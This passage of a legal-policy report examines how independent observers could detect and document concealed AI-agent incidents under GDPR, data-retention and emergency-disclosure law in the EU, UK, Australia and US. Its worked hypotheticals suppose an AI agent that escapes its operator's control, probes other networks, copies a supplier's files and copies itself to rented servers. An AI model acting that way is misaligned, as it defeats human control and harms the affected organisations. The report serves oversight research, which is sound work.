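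National governments have sided with the regulators on the definition. They agreed their position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It keeps the existing wording, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the governments also want new rules on pseudonymisation, with technical and legal advice from the Board. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position.

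The European Parliament has not yet agreed its own position, which it must do before the institutions can negotiate a final text. Rudl expects it to do so in February 2027. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, by noyb's count. On 19 November 2026, a coalition that includes the French human rights league LDH was still appealing to lawmakers, in LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026). The old definition, as the Court has interpreted it, therefore still applies in December 2026.

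### Whether the GDPR applies, and on what ground

Suppose a small non-profit group in Utrecht runs a network telescope of 256 addresses and scans all of IPv4 once a week. It hopes to find traces of AI agents doing things their owners have not disclosed.

Article 3 of the GDPR covers the group because it is based in the EU, wherever it keeps its servers. A similar group in Ohio would come under the GDPR only if it offered goods or services to people in the EU or monitored their behaviour there. To decide whether collecting data counts as monitoring, European regulators look at whether the collector means to analyse or profile individuals. Following one Dutch household's address for months to see what its devices do would probably count, while counting the packets that reach each port probably would not. Renting a server in Frankfurt would not by itself bring the Ohio group under the GDPR,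 although the hosting company would have duties of its own.

American researchers can easily overlook this. *Web Scraping for Research* (Brown, Gruen and colleagues, 2024) reminds them that the applicable law can depend on where the researcher, the data source and the people in the data are. Volunteers can't count on the GDPR's exemption for purely personal or household activity. In 2014 the CJEU denied the exemption to a man whose home security camera also filmed the street, and a honeypot run at home similarly records strangers.

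The Utrecht group then needs one of the legal grounds in Article 6. Consent is impractical, and the ground for protecting someone's life is meant for emergencies. That leaves Article 6(1)(f), which allows processing that is necessary for a legitimate interest unless the interests or rights of the people concerned outweigh it. The group must be able to explain what its interest is, why less data would not do, and why the effect on those people is acceptable. The people concerned can also object later. A public university would more often rely on a separate ground for tasks in the public interest.

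Recital 49 in the GDPR's preamble says that processing strictly necessary for network security is a legitimate interest. It lists public authorities, computer emergency teams, network operators and suppliers of security products and services, but not academics or volunteers. The group could compare itself to a security supplier if it warns networks about the flaws it finds. It would have to justify exposing a company's secret separately, because that is a different purpose.

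The Court has been fairly generous about legitimate interests. *Breyer* also concerned a German law that, on a strict reading, let websites keep visitors' data after a visit only for billing. The Court held that a country cannot rule out other purposes in advance, because EU law requires weighing the interests in each case. The government might have a legitimate interest in keeping its sites running. In 2021, the Court accepted that copyright holders could in principle have the IP addresses of people sharing films over a peer-to-peer network systematically recorded. Mircom, the company that brought the case, wanted the addresses so that it could demand money. A non-profit group that collects addresses to study dangerous AI systems has at least as respectable a purpose, although it also records many people who have done nothing wrong.

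### Notice when nobody can be contacted

People normally have a right to know who holds their data and why. When the data comes from somewhere other than the person concerned, Article 14 of the GDPR makes an exception if telling people would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, particularly in scientific research. Researchers must still protect people's interests, for instance by publishing the information. A web page explaining the project, which careful scanners already provide, would do much to meet this requirement. Under Article 11, researchers also don't have to identify people merely to comply with the GDPR.

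A recent ruling casts doubt on whether a telescope owner can use the exception. The case, *Storstockholms Lokaltrafik* (CJEU, 2025), concerned ticket inspectors in Stockholm who wore body cameras. The Court held that the company was collecting data directly from the passengers it filmed, so it was subject to Article 13, which has no exception for disproportionate effort, rather than Article 14. Mondaq's *New CJEU decision on body worn cameras and the duty to inform* explains that observing a person is enough to count as direct collection, even if the person does nothing knowingly.

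The ruling was about cameras, so applying it to packets is only an inference. But a telescope owner also learns about people solely by recording what they or their devices do. If Article 13 applies, the owner has to inform every sender when the packet arrives, which is practically impossible. The Court allowed the Stockholm company to put the most important information on a warning sign and the rest somewhere easy to find. A scanner can do something similar with a web page at its own address, and a honeypot can display a banner. A telescope that never replies cannot show senders a notice. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would add a research exception to Article 13, which would largely solve the problem.

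### Research, suspected crimes and transfers abroad

The GDPR gives scientific research some privileges. Researchers can reuse data collected for another purpose, such as a university's security logs, and may be able to keep them for longer. In return, Article 89 requires safeguards, especially to ensure that researchers collect no more data than the study needs. They must use data that don't identify anyone if the study can succeed that way.

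The Utrecht group would first have to show that it does scientific research. The GDPR's articles don't define the term. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) notes that the Digital Omnibus would define it for the first time. The Commission's draft would require research to aim at adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing and to follow the ethical standards of its field. It would allow research that also serves commercial interests, and research done outside universities. Britain adopted its own broad definition in 2025. A group that mainly publishes investigations might do better to rely on the exemptions for journalism, which each EU country writes for itself.

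Article 10 is a greater obstacle for anyone studying attacks. It allows only official bodies, and others whom EU or national law specifically authorises, to process data about criminal convictions and offences. A log showing that an address tried stolen passwords on a honeypot might count as data about an offence. British law expressly includes alleged offences, but it also authorises some processing for research in the public interest. Elsewhere the rules depend on national law, so the group would need local advice before compiling a list of suspects.

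There is a good argument that most attack logs fall outside Article 10, because an address doesn't show who committed the offence. Many attacks come from hijacked cameras and home routers whose owners are also victims. Recording that an address sent certain packets would be more accurate, and legally safer for the group, than calling its user an attacker.

The GDPR also restricts sending personal data outside the EU. Regulators don't consider it a transfer when someone in Berlin sends a packet to a telescope in Michigan, because no organisation in Europe has passed the data on. But if the Utrecht group emails its logs to a colleague in Michigan, that is a transfer and needs a legal mechanism, usually a standard contract approved by the Commission. The EU–US framework of 2023 is simpler, but it covers only American organisations that sign up and are policed by certain federal agencies, which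 leaves out most universities.

### Three ways to disguise an address

Anonymous data fall outside the GDPR, so observers often try to disguise the addresses they hold. The original addresses in this example come from ranges set aside for documentation. Two are neighbours, and the third belongs to a different network. The hashes are invented and shortened.

| Original | Truncated | Hashed | Prefix-preserving encryption |
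|---|---|---|---|
| 203.0.113.20 | 203.0.113.0 | 9c41e7 | 243.94.201.143 |
| 203.0.113.77 | 203.0.113.0 | 2ab80f | 243.94.201.210 |
| 198.51.100.20 | 198.51.100.0 | e6035d | 250.160.58.7 |

Truncation replaces the last part of the address with zero. An analyst can still see which network the traffic came from, but can't tell neighbours on that network apart or count the machines. Nobody can recover the lost digits from the truncated address alone, but there are only 256 possibilities, and other details in the record may point to one. Truncation protects people less well in IPv6, where the first half of an address often identifies a single household's connection.

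Hashing runs each address through a formula that always gives the same output for the same input. The analyst can still count machines and follow each one over time, but can no longer see which addresses are neighbours. A plain hash is very weak protection, because a good graphics card can hash every IPv4 address in about a second and look for matches. Adding a key to the formula prevents this as long as the key stays secret. If the observer destroys the key, even they cannot repeat the calculation.

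Prefix-preserving encryption gives each address a distinct substitute but keeps neighbouring addresses together. In binary, the first two addresses share their first 25 of 32 digits, and so do their substitutes. This is useful for studying networks because the analyst can see that two suspicious machines have neighbouring addresses without knowing the real addresses. Anyone with the key can recover the originals.

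An attacker without the key can sometimes undo part of the substitution. Suppose the attacker sends the telescope an unusual burst of packets from 203.0.113.20, then finds that burst in the published data under 243.94.201.143. The attacker now knows which original address that substitute stands for. Since 243.94.201.210 matches the substitute for exactly the first 25 binary digits, its original must lie between 203.0.113.64 and 203.0.113.127, which reduces 4.3 billion possibilities to 64. The same method reveals much less about the third address, which could still be any of about 134 million.

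### When disguising the data hides the pattern

Suppose an AI agent on a company's network is quietly probing other organisations, and only a few of its packets reach the Utrecht telescope each day. Truncating the source address would mix those packets with traffic from up to 255 neighbouring machines. A keyed hash would let the group link the packets to each other until it changed the key, but would hide whose network the agent was on. Prefix-preserving encryption would also hide whose network it was. The group can avoid part of the problem by adding the network operator's name to each record before disguising the address.

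In 2008, Martin Burkhart and colleagues used three weeks of traffic from a medium-sized backbone network to measure how truncating IP addresses affects anomaly detection. For machines inside the network, counting distinct addresses became useless after the removal of only four bits. For outside machines, a measure of how evenly traffic was spread across addresses hardly changed even after the removal of 20 bits. An observer can therefore truncate heavily and still notice some large disturbances, but may miss a single machine whose traffic is meant to go unnoticed.

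European regulators have traditionally been strict about what counts as anonymous. In a 2014 opinion, they asked whether anyone could still single out a person, link records about the same person, or infer something about them. They classed hashing as pseudonymisation, and thought that detailed records remained personal data for everyone as long as somebody kept the originals, a view that is hard to reconcile with *SRB*. A dataset that passes all three tests is unlikely to be very useful for following one machine over several weeks.

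But Article 89 of the GDPR requires researchers to anonymise data only where the research can succeed without identifying people. If the Utrecht group can show that it needs full addresses, it may keep them for as long as the work requires, with strict limits on who sees them. It could store the key separately from the records, or give it to someone outside the group. Another option, which Jeffrey Mogul and Martin Arlitt suggested in 2006, is to leave the traffic with its holder and send the analysis program there. The holder checks the program and returns only the results, so the outside researcher never receives an address.

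Publishing raw data is much harder to justify. In January 2022 the Belgian data-protection authority fined EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit that studies disinformation, €2,700 and personally fined one of its researchers €1,200. They had studied tweets about a French political scandal and then put the underlying data online, covering more than 55,000 Twitter accounts, without proper safeguards such as pseudonymisation. The authority imposed the fines even though the tweets were already public, but the amounts were small compared with the GDPR's maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Utrecht group could publish its counts and methods and let reviewers inspect the addresses privately.

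The GDPR may give the least protection to the addresses that matter most to such an investigation. A block of addresses that a company uses for its servers usually doesn't relate to an identifiable person, so the group could keep those in full and disguise everyone else's. This won't work if the agent operates from hijacked home devices or from a rented cloud server, whose address may have belonged to another customer the day before. The group then needs the full addresses of people unconnected to the company and has to justify keeping them.

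## How long may traffic records be kept, and who may see them?

Data-protection law requires holders of traffic records to delete personal data once they no longer need it, a principle called storage limitation. Data-retention laws, by contrast, require phone and internet companies to keep certain records for a set time in case the authorities want them. Neither does much to help independent observers, so someone who starts investigating an incident weeks after it began can use only what they recorded themselves or what a company still has and is willing to share.

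### The duty to delete

Article 5 of the GDPR lets holders keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as their purpose requires. It sets no fixed period, so each holder has to choose one and be able to defend it. The ePrivacy Directive is stricter with phone and internet providers, which must erase or anonymise traffic data once they no longer need it to carry the communication, except for what they need for billing and a few other purposes.

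Providers need little traffic data to bill customers who pay a flat monthly fee. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice let Deutsche Telekom keep its customers' IP addresses for seven days to deal with faults and abuse. The law firm Gleiss Lutz's summary, *German Government’s draft bill on IP address retention in criminal proceedings*, reports that many German providers now keep the data linking an address to a customer for only a few days.

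Researchers have more freedom under the GDPR's research rules. The Utrecht group with the network telescope could probably justify keeping several years of traffic if it needs old records to recognise new behaviour. It could keep plain packet counts forever, because these identify nobody. The United States has no general federal limit on how long data may be kept, and the Merit telescope's archive there covers nearly twenty years.

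### What the EU's highest court allows

After the bombings in Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005, the EU adopted the Data Retention Directive (2006), which made providers keep records of who had contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the directive because it covered practically everyone in Europe, including people with no link to any crime, and set no proper limits on who could see the records. The Court still accepted that governments may use such records against serious crime.

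National retention laws remained in force. The day after the ruling, the Swedish provider Tele2 told its regulator that it would stop keeping the data, and the regulator ordered it to continue. The Court decided that dispute in *Tele2* (2016), together with a British case that the politician Tom Watson had helped to bring. It held that countries may not make providers keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime, but may require targeted retention to fight serious crime, for example in a district where objective evidence suggests a high risk of it. The police normally need approval from a court or an independent body before they see the data.

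Several governments objected that targeting was impractical. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case named after a French digital-rights group, the Court kept its general ban but allowed exceptions that depend on how much the data reveal. With one change from 2024, the rules on keeping everybody's data are now:

| Data | What can justify keeping everybody's |
|---|---|
| All traffic and location data | A genuine threat to national security, present or foreseeable, and only for a limited time |
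| Source IP addresses (those the users themselves had) | Serious crime, for no longer than strictly necessary; since 2024 any crime, if providers store the addresses separately |
| Subscribers' names and other identity details | Any crime |

The 2024 change came from a case about Hadopi, a French scheme against illegal file-sharing. Copyright holders collect the IP addresses of people who share films and music, and a public agency gets the matching names from internet providers and sends warnings. Under the 2020 ruling, sharing a film was not a serious enough crime to justify keeping everyone's addresses. In April 2024 the Court allowed providers to keep them for such offences if the law requires "watertight" separation from other data, so that nobody can combine the data into a picture of someone's private life. It reasoned that an IP address may be the only way to trace a person who commits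 an offence online.

Some lawyers call the ruling a turnaround, some call it a refinement, and others see it as a decision about one unusual scheme, according to *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026). The EU's data-protection regulators say the ruling's reasoning cannot justify keeping traffic data that is more revealing.

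Maciej Szpunar, one of the advocates general who advise the Court, disagrees. In September 2026 he proposed letting countries order providers to retain all traffic and location data, even outside national security cases, if the providers keep each category of data separate for the whole period (*Retention of electronic communications data*, CJEU, 2026). The judges don't have to follow this advice and have not yet ruled. In *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission’s mass data retention*, Berthélémy and Lund (2026) urge the judges to reject it, but point out that the Court followed Szpunar in the Hadopi case.

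The case concerns a Belgian law on the data that providers keep to detect fraud and security breaches. Szpunar considers it unlawful, partly because it sometimes lets providers decide what to keep and extend the retention period. If the Court adopts the whole opinion, governments could order much more retention, and providers could lose some freedom over their own security logs. That would leave independent observers worse off, because a provider is more likely to be free to share its own logs than records it holds under a government order.

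### Plans in Brussels and Berlin

The European Commission wants a new EU data retention law. It had planned to finish an impact assessment by March 2026 and perhaps propose a law by the end of June. *Towards new EU data retention rules* (González Vidal and Mildebrath, 2026) found in July that the assessment had not yet appeared and that at least one influential government had reservations. Berthélémy and Lund were still writing about the Commission's plans in late November.

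Most member states want providers to keep records for about a year, and for at least six months. TechRadar's *The EU prepares ground for wider data retention* says the plans could also cover messaging apps, virtual private networks and hosting companies. Of these, hosting companies would matter most for AI incidents, since an AI agent is more likely to run on a rented server than on a home broadband line.

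Germany has gone further on its own. The government sent its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer IP-Adressspeicherung* (Bundesregierung, 2026), to parliament in June. Internet access providers would have to keep four things for three months:

- the public IP address they gave a customer
- the port numbers, where they need these to tell customers apart
- identifiers for the line and the user
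- the times when the customer's use of the address began and ended, to the second

Port numbers help identify a customer because providers often put many customers behind one public address. The bill forbids storing what anyone said or which online services they used.

The bill also introduces preservation orders, often called "quick freeze", which would let a prosecutor order a provider to stop deleting other traffic data about people connected with a suspected crime for up to three months. A court could add three more. Both parts of the bill face opposition. Experts disagreed sharply at a parliamentary hearing on 7 October, and on 16 November the Pirate Party was still urging the Bundestag to reject compulsory address storage. A day later, *OpenChaos am 03. Dezember* (CCC Cologne, 2026), a notice from a hackers' club, described the bill as close to adoption. Providers would then have six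 months to comply, so they may not hold a full three months of addresses until the second half of 2027.

Retention periods vary widely elsewhere in the EU. Poland requires providers to keep data for 12 months. Italy also requires 12 months for internet traffic data, but in practice the period is six years where the authorities are investigating terrorism or organised crime. Austria and Slovenia have no general retention duty and rely on freezing data that providers already hold, for up to 12 months in Austria and 60 days in Slovenia.

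### Britain, Australia and the United States

**The UK** imposes retention company by company. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can give a company a notice to keep communications data for up to 12 months, if a judicial commissioner approves. A notice can cover "internet connection records", which show what online services a device connected to, so British records could be much more revealing than the German ones would be. Companies generally may not disclose that they have received a notice, so outsiders can't tell which networks are keeping records under one.

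**Australia** has since 2015 required providers to keep communications data for two years. The records cover the source, time, duration and type of a communication, and the location of the equipment. For phone calls and emails they also include the destination, but Parliament excluded web-browsing history. A record may therefore show who was using an internet connection without showing which servers they contacted.

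**The United States** has no general retention mandate, although a federal rule requires phone companies to keep billing records of toll calls for 18 months. Under section 2703(f) of the federal criminal code, a government body can ask a provider to preserve records it already has while the government seeks a court order or other legal process. The provider must then keep them for 90 days, and for another 90 if the government renews the request. No judge has to approve the request. It can be sent to cloud companies as well as internet providers, so it can apply to a rented server that the German bill would not cover. It cannot recover deleted records or oblige a provider to start collecting new ones.

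### Who may see the records

Governments create these stores for their own authorities to use. Under the German bill, police, prosecutors and the intelligence services could ask who had been using an IP address. The Pirate Party objects in *Quick Freeze statt Generalverdacht* (Piratenpartei, 2026) that investigators would need only an initial suspicion of some offence and no judge's order. The great majority of EU countries require a court's involvement before the authorities see more revealing traffic and location data. In Britain, an independent office approves most police requests. Australian agencies on an approved list need no warrant unless they are trying to identify a journalist's source.

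A university, newspaper or volunteer group has no such route. The German bill also bans using the stored addresses for anything except answering the authorities. A provider could not search them to help a researcher, even if it suspected a customer of hiding something. It would also have to keep preservation orders secret from third parties, so the researcher might never learn that the evidence still exists.

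Providers also keep records for their own business purposes, and outsiders have a better chance of seeing those. American law often lets a provider share such records with a private researcher, as long as they don't include the content of communications. An outsider can also ask a provider to delay deleting records, but the provider may refuse, and in Europe it would need a lawful reason to agree. Organisations attacked by an AI agent can keep and share their own logs, subject to data-protection law.

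An outsider's remaining option is to persuade an authority to order a provider to preserve the records. Since August 2026, an EU regulation has let authorities in one member state send such orders directly to providers in another. But persuading an official may be impossible if the government is hiding the incident.

### An incident suspected on day 45

Suppose that on day 0 an AI agent escapes the control of the company operating it and starts probing other organisations from the company's network. On day 3 one of its packets reaches the Utrecht group's telescope. On day 10 it copies files from a supplier, and on day 20 the company shuts it down without announcing it. Nobody outside the company suspects anything until day 45.

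The company's internet provider deletes its flow records after 30 days. A retention law like the German bill is in force, and the telescope's owner keeps everything.

| Record | What survives on day 45 | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's flow records, 30 days | Days 15 to 45 | Which machines the company's addresses contacted from day 15, when, and how much data moved | When the agent started, or that it took files on day 10 |
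| Address records, three months | Day 0 onwards | Which customer had a given address at a given second | What that customer did with it |
| Telescope archive | Everything that reached the telescope | That a packet bearing the company's address arrived on day 3 | Anything the agent did elsewhere |

The flow records no longer include the most important event, the copying of files on day 10. They still cover the last six days of the agent's activity, but the provider deletes another day's records every day, and from day 51 nothing about the agent is left. If the provider were American and a government body sent a preservation request on day 45, the provider would have to keep the surviving records until day 135, or day 225 with a renewal.

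The address records last longer but are of little use without an address and a time from another source, which the telescope can supply here. Its log might show that a packet arrived from a certain address and port at 02:14:07 on day 3. Until about day 93, the police could ask the provider who had been using that address at that time, which gives the outsider roughly seven weeks to interest them in the case. If many customers share the address, the log must also include the port, and a clock that is a few seconds wrong could lead the police to the wrong customer.

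In many cases the address records would add nothing. A large company often has its own block of addresses, publicly registered in its name, so anyone can identify it without the provider's help. The German bill applies only to companies that provide internet access, so it would not help if the agent ran on a rented cloud server. The cloud company would know which customer had rented the server, but might have no duty to keep or share that record.

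The telescope archive is the only one of the three records the outsider can use without anyone's permission. It can show that the probing had begun by day 3, which would contradict a company's claim that its first problem came on day 15. But the sender of a packet can forge its source address, and the address can't be verified with a telescope that never replies. One packet is therefore weak evidence, but a repeated pattern that matches the provider's flow records from day 15 would be much stronger. The archive can also identify the company only if the telescope's owner kept the original addresses, or the key to any disguised ones.

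None of these records proves that the agent took the supplier's files. The best evidence is probably in the supplier's logs, if the supplier kept them for more than 35 days.

### The case against keeping more

Longer retention would have helped here, but it would also mean keeping records of the contacts of millions of people who have done nothing wrong. Even without content, a record of a call to a cancer clinic, a connection to a gay dating service at midnight or a week of messages to a union organiser can reveal a lot about someone, and a year of such records reveals far more. The Court of Justice has held since 2014 that storing them interferes with people's rights even if no official ever looks at them. People who know their contacts are being recorded may avoid some of them, and later rules about access cannot undo that.

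Stored records can also be stolen, a risk that deleting them removes. In 2024 AT&T disclosed that hackers had taken call and text records covering about six months of 2022 for nearly all its mobile customers. Legislators who create a store of records also can't promise how a future government will use it.

Legal limits on these stores have tended to loosen. The Court allowed general retention for national security as an exception, but Berthélémy and Lund say the exception has become permanent in practice in France and Denmark. French authorities have continuously affirmed a threat since 1994. Belgium adopted "targeted" retention, but the same campaigners say its criteria cover almost the whole country. The Court itself allowed general retention of IP addresses to fight serious crime, then extended this to file-sharing less than four years later.

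Supporters of retention have little evidence of benefits to weigh against these drawbacks. A 2020 study for the Commission found that police forces could not give reliable figures on how often the records had been decisive. Mildebrath and González Vidal describe what they call the first academic study of the effect on crime, published in 2026 and covering 11 EU countries. It found that crime fell after countries introduced retention, but that the drop took at least a year to appear. The cause appeared to be deterrence, not more arrests. The drop in crime is a real benefit, but it depends on people believing that they are being watched, and opponents fear the effect of that belief on everyone else.

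Shorter periods may achieve most of what the police need. Germany's federal police examined about 66,000 suspected cases involving images of child abuse. They calculated that keeping address records for 14 days would have let them identify the connection in about 85% of cases, and 26 days in about 90%. The government's bill sets the period at three months and provides for no separate evaluation of whether that long a period is necessary.

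Retention may also make concealed incidents harder to expose, because it could reveal a journalist's source without giving the journalist new evidence. The first person outside management to learn of an incident will often be an employee. If that employee uploads documents to a journalist from home, their provider's records could help identify them. The company can't search those records, but it can report a theft of trade secrets, and under the German bill the police could then find out, without asking a judge, who had been using an IP address. A lawyer for Germany's journalists' association told the October hearing that the uncertainty this creates could discourage investigative reporting.

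BDK (2025), the German detectives' association, replies that an IP address is the only lead in many cases. Preservation orders, which privacy groups prefer, save only what a provider has not yet deleted. If the provider in the example had kept its records for seven days, an order on day 45 would have saved nothing from before the company shut the agent down. The federal police figures are also a poor guide to this kind of case, because investigators often discover computer intrusions late and the police themselves caution against applying the figures to other crimes.

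That reply is a stronger argument for keeping address records for a few months than for keeping a history of everyone's contacts. An address record reveals little until someone produces a log that shows misconduct from that address. A general store of contacts would have captured the theft on day 10, but only by recording everyone else's contacts that day, and the outsider still could not have seen it. Privacy groups that oppose both kinds of store have to accept that some incidents discovered late will never be fully reconstructed.

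## Do emergency exceptions exist, and who can use them?

American, European and British law all contain emergency exceptions that permit otherwise unlawful monitoring or disclosure. Nearly all of these exceptions help either the organisation that already holds the data or the authorities that want it. None gives an independent observer a right to look at somebody else's records or traffic. An outsider who breaks the law to expose a danger can plead necessity, a general defence to criminal charges. Courts rarely accept it, although a German appeal court did in 2018 for activists who had secretly filmed inside a pig farm.

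How much the exceptions help depends on what has happened. AI agents might have disabled a hospital's network and endangered patients, or copied themselves to rented servers without injuring anyone yet. Or an outsider might suspect, without firm evidence, that a company is hiding an incident.

### What American companies may volunteer

Section 2702 of the federal criminal code normally bars communications providers from volunteering customers' data to the government. The U.S. Code (2018) makes an exception if the provider "in good faith, believes" that an emergency involving "danger of death or serious physical injury to any person" requires disclosure without delay. The exception covers stored messages and customer records. It sets no time limit, but the data must relate to the emergency.

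The provider makes this decision alone, without a judge's approval, and may refuse a request from the police. The original rules required a reasonable belief in an immediate danger, but Congress relaxed that standard for messages in 2002 and for customer records in 2006. A provider that is honestly mistaken should now be safe from liability. Each year, the attorney general must tell Congress how many accounts the Justice Department received data from this way.

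Criminals have exploited the emergency exception. In 2021, Apple and Meta gave customer data to hackers who posed as police officers making urgent requests. The companies had little time to check, and refusing a real request could have led to a death. Impersonation would be even easier if the exception also covered requests from private investigators, who have no official email addresses or badge numbers to verify.

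In the hospital attack, an internet provider or cloud company could use the exception to give police its logs of the agents' activity, whether or not anyone had committed a crime. To share logs of the copied agents, the provider would have to sincerely believe that the agents endangered somebody's life and that waiting for a court order would take too long. Some AI researchers might believe that, but a cloud company's lawyers would probably want more evidence.

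This exception permits disclosure only to a "governmental entity", so a provider can't use it to give stored messages to a private researcher, even if the researcher could save lives with them. The provider can give the researcher customer records without an emergency. If the agents are attacking the provider itself, it may be able to share messages under another exception in Section 2702, which permits disclosure where necessary to protect the provider's own rights or property and doesn't specify who may receive them. An outside security firm could therefore see the messages if the provider needed its help.

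### When American police can start without a judge

Police normally need a judge's order before they intercept the content of communications. Section 2518(7), in the U.S. Code's *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*, lets an officer start without one if there is no time to get it. A senior Justice Department official, or the chief prosecutor of a state or locality, must have specially designated the officer. The officer must reasonably determine that the emergency involves one of three things:

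- "immediate danger of death or serious physical injury"
- a conspiracy that threatens national security
- a conspiracy characteristic of organised crime

There must also be grounds on which a judge could have issued the order. The officer has 48 hours to apply for it. If the judge refuses, the interception must stop and the law treats the recording as illegal.

Section 3125 provides a similar emergency exception for metadata. The U.S. Code's *Pen Registers and Trap and Trace Devices* (2024) also covers "an immediate threat to a national security interest" and "an ongoing attack on a protected computer", two triggers that suit AI incidents better. The attack must be a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. The deadline is stricter than for content, since the court must have issued the order within 48 hours. But the order is much easier to get, because the judge must grant it once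 the government certifies that the data is likely to be relevant to a criminal investigation.

Both shortcuts are for cases where somebody may have committed a crime. A wiretap order requires probable cause to believe that "an individual" is committing, has committed or is about to commit a listed offence. If an AI agent attacks a hospital against its operator's wishes, there may be no such individual, because the main computer crimes require intent. This probably wouldn't stop the police in the first few hours, when they could reasonably suspect a human attacker, but it could become a problem once the operator shows that nobody ordered the attack.

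The computer-trespasser rule in section 2511(2)(i) has a similar weakness. It lets official investigators record an intruder's traffic with the computer owner's permission, but they must have reasonable grounds to think the traffic is relevant to their investigation and must leave out everybody else's communications. The rule is more flexible than the two emergency shortcuts because it requires no emergency and sets no deadline.

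However, the definition of a trespasser fits AI agents badly. The U.S. Code defines a trespasser as a "person" who accesses a computer without authorisation, and its definition of a person lists people and organisations but not software. Investigators would have to argue that they were recording the communications of whoever ran the agent. The definition of a trespasser also excludes anyone known to have an existing contract with the computer's owner for access to it, so a cloud company could have trouble treating a customer as a trespasser when AI agents run on servers rented through that customer's account.

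Section 2518 allows someone working under a government contract, such as a private expert, to carry out an interception under an officer's supervision. But the contractor is then no longer an independent observer, and cannot use this power if the government is hiding the incident.

### The 2015 information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets private organisations monitor their own systems "for cybersecurity purposes", regardless of other laws, and monitor someone else's with that owner's written consent. It applies whether or not there is an emergency. According to the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, the permitted monitoring includes information passing through the system, so it can cover content that the Wiretap Act would otherwise protect.

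An organisation can also share "cyber threat indicators" with the government or any private body. These are details that help others recognise a threat, such as an attack's source address or method. The organisation must first remove any personal information it knows is not directly related to the threat. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) notes that the Act protects organisations from liability for monitoring but not for operating defensive measures, such as software that blocks an attacker.

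This is the most useful American exception for an outsider. If the hospital signs a consent form, a non-profit group could monitor the hospital's network for the agents. A cloud company could also let researchers watch its servers for copied agents, although its contracts with customers might cause difficulties. Neither the group nor the researchers would have to wait until someone was in danger. But a company that wants to hide an incident won't sign, and under the Act, receiving one indicator creates no right to receive others.

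An indicator that a company shares with a state or local government under the Act is exempt from that government's open-records laws, so a journalist can't get it through a records request. The government also generally can't use the indicator to take enforcement action against lawful activity. These protections encourage companies to tell officials about attacks, which helps officials defend other networks, but they also let a company report an incident and keep it fairly quiet.

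Companies have recently had trouble knowing whether the Act is in force. It expired on 30 September 2025. In November, Congress extended it to 30 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). After another short lapse, President Trump signed a renewal on 3 February that lasted until the end of September. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains that this renewal applied retroactively to the original expiry date. That should protect companies that kept sharing information during the gaps. A stopgap funding bill then extended the Act to 11 December 2026, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

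The Act is therefore still in force in early December 2026, but it will expire within days unless Congress extends it. In November, Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House of Representatives had put a ten-year extension in its annual defence bill but the Senate had not. Thirty-five business groups had asked for the extension, partly because of how quickly AI systems can now exploit software flaws. Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant Senate committee, will not support a long renewal without new limits on the government's contacts with social media companies.

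The uncertainty may have done less damage than those groups fear. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that existing sharing had not changed much, though he thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged newcomers. He also said the Act's definitions could arguably cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but he wanted Congress to add newer problems such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by collecting its answers. If the Act lapses again, organisations will have to rely on the ordinary exceptions in the wiretap laws.

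### European and British rules for emergencies

Article 6(1)(d) of the GDPR allows anyone to process personal data when necessary to protect the "vital interests" of any living person. Recital 46, in the law's preamble, describes these as interests essential for somebody's life and gives epidemics and natural or man-made disasters as examples. If the person at risk is not the person whose data is processed, whoever processes the data should normally rely on this legal ground only when no other ground clearly fits. The exception has no fixed time limit, but it applies only as long as the processing is necessary.

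An outsider can rely on this ground for data it already has. If the group in Utrecht found the hospital's attackers in its telescope records, it could send their addresses to the hospital straight away. Handling patients' medical data would be harder to justify, because the GDPR's separate rule for health data generally requires that the patient be unable to consent. The group also could not use this ground to collect data in case it one day saves a life. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that a social media company could not rely on vital interests in an abstract, preventive way.

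Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 goes further by creating a list of "recognised legitimate interests", which includes responding to an emergency. An organisation using personal data for a listed purpose does not have to weigh that purpose against the rights of the people concerned. Public authorities cannot rely on the list for their official tasks, so this exception, unusually, helps private organisations more than the state.

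The definition of an emergency comes from the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 and covers events that threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security in the UK or one of its regions. Disruption of health services can count, but disruption at one small hospital might not be serious enough. The copied agents would qualify only if they threatened damage that serious. The 2025 list also includes detecting and investigating crime, which might suit an outsider better if there is evidence of a crime.

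These grounds in the GDPR and the British Act let people use data in an emergency, but they are exceptions only to data-protection law. A person who taps the hospital's cable or breaks into the AI company's server to get the data still needs permission under wiretap or computer-misuse law.

**Scanning by national response teams.** Each EU member state appoints computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs) to deal with cyberattacks. Article 11 of the NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, allows them to carry out "proactive non-intrusive scanning" of publicly accessible systems at the organisations the directive covers. They don't need consent, suspicion or an emergency. But the scans must look for vulnerable or badly configured systems and must not disrupt services, and the CSIRT must warn the organisation concerned.

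The directive covers most larger hospitals and cloud companies. It does not cover a company just for developing AI, although some AI developers may be covered because they also provide cloud services. A CSIRT could therefore find an exposed server at the hospital or the cloud company, but its scanning power is meant for finding weaknesses, not for finding out what an AI agent did. If the organisation agrees, the CSIRT can do much more, including helping to monitor the organisation's network in near real time.

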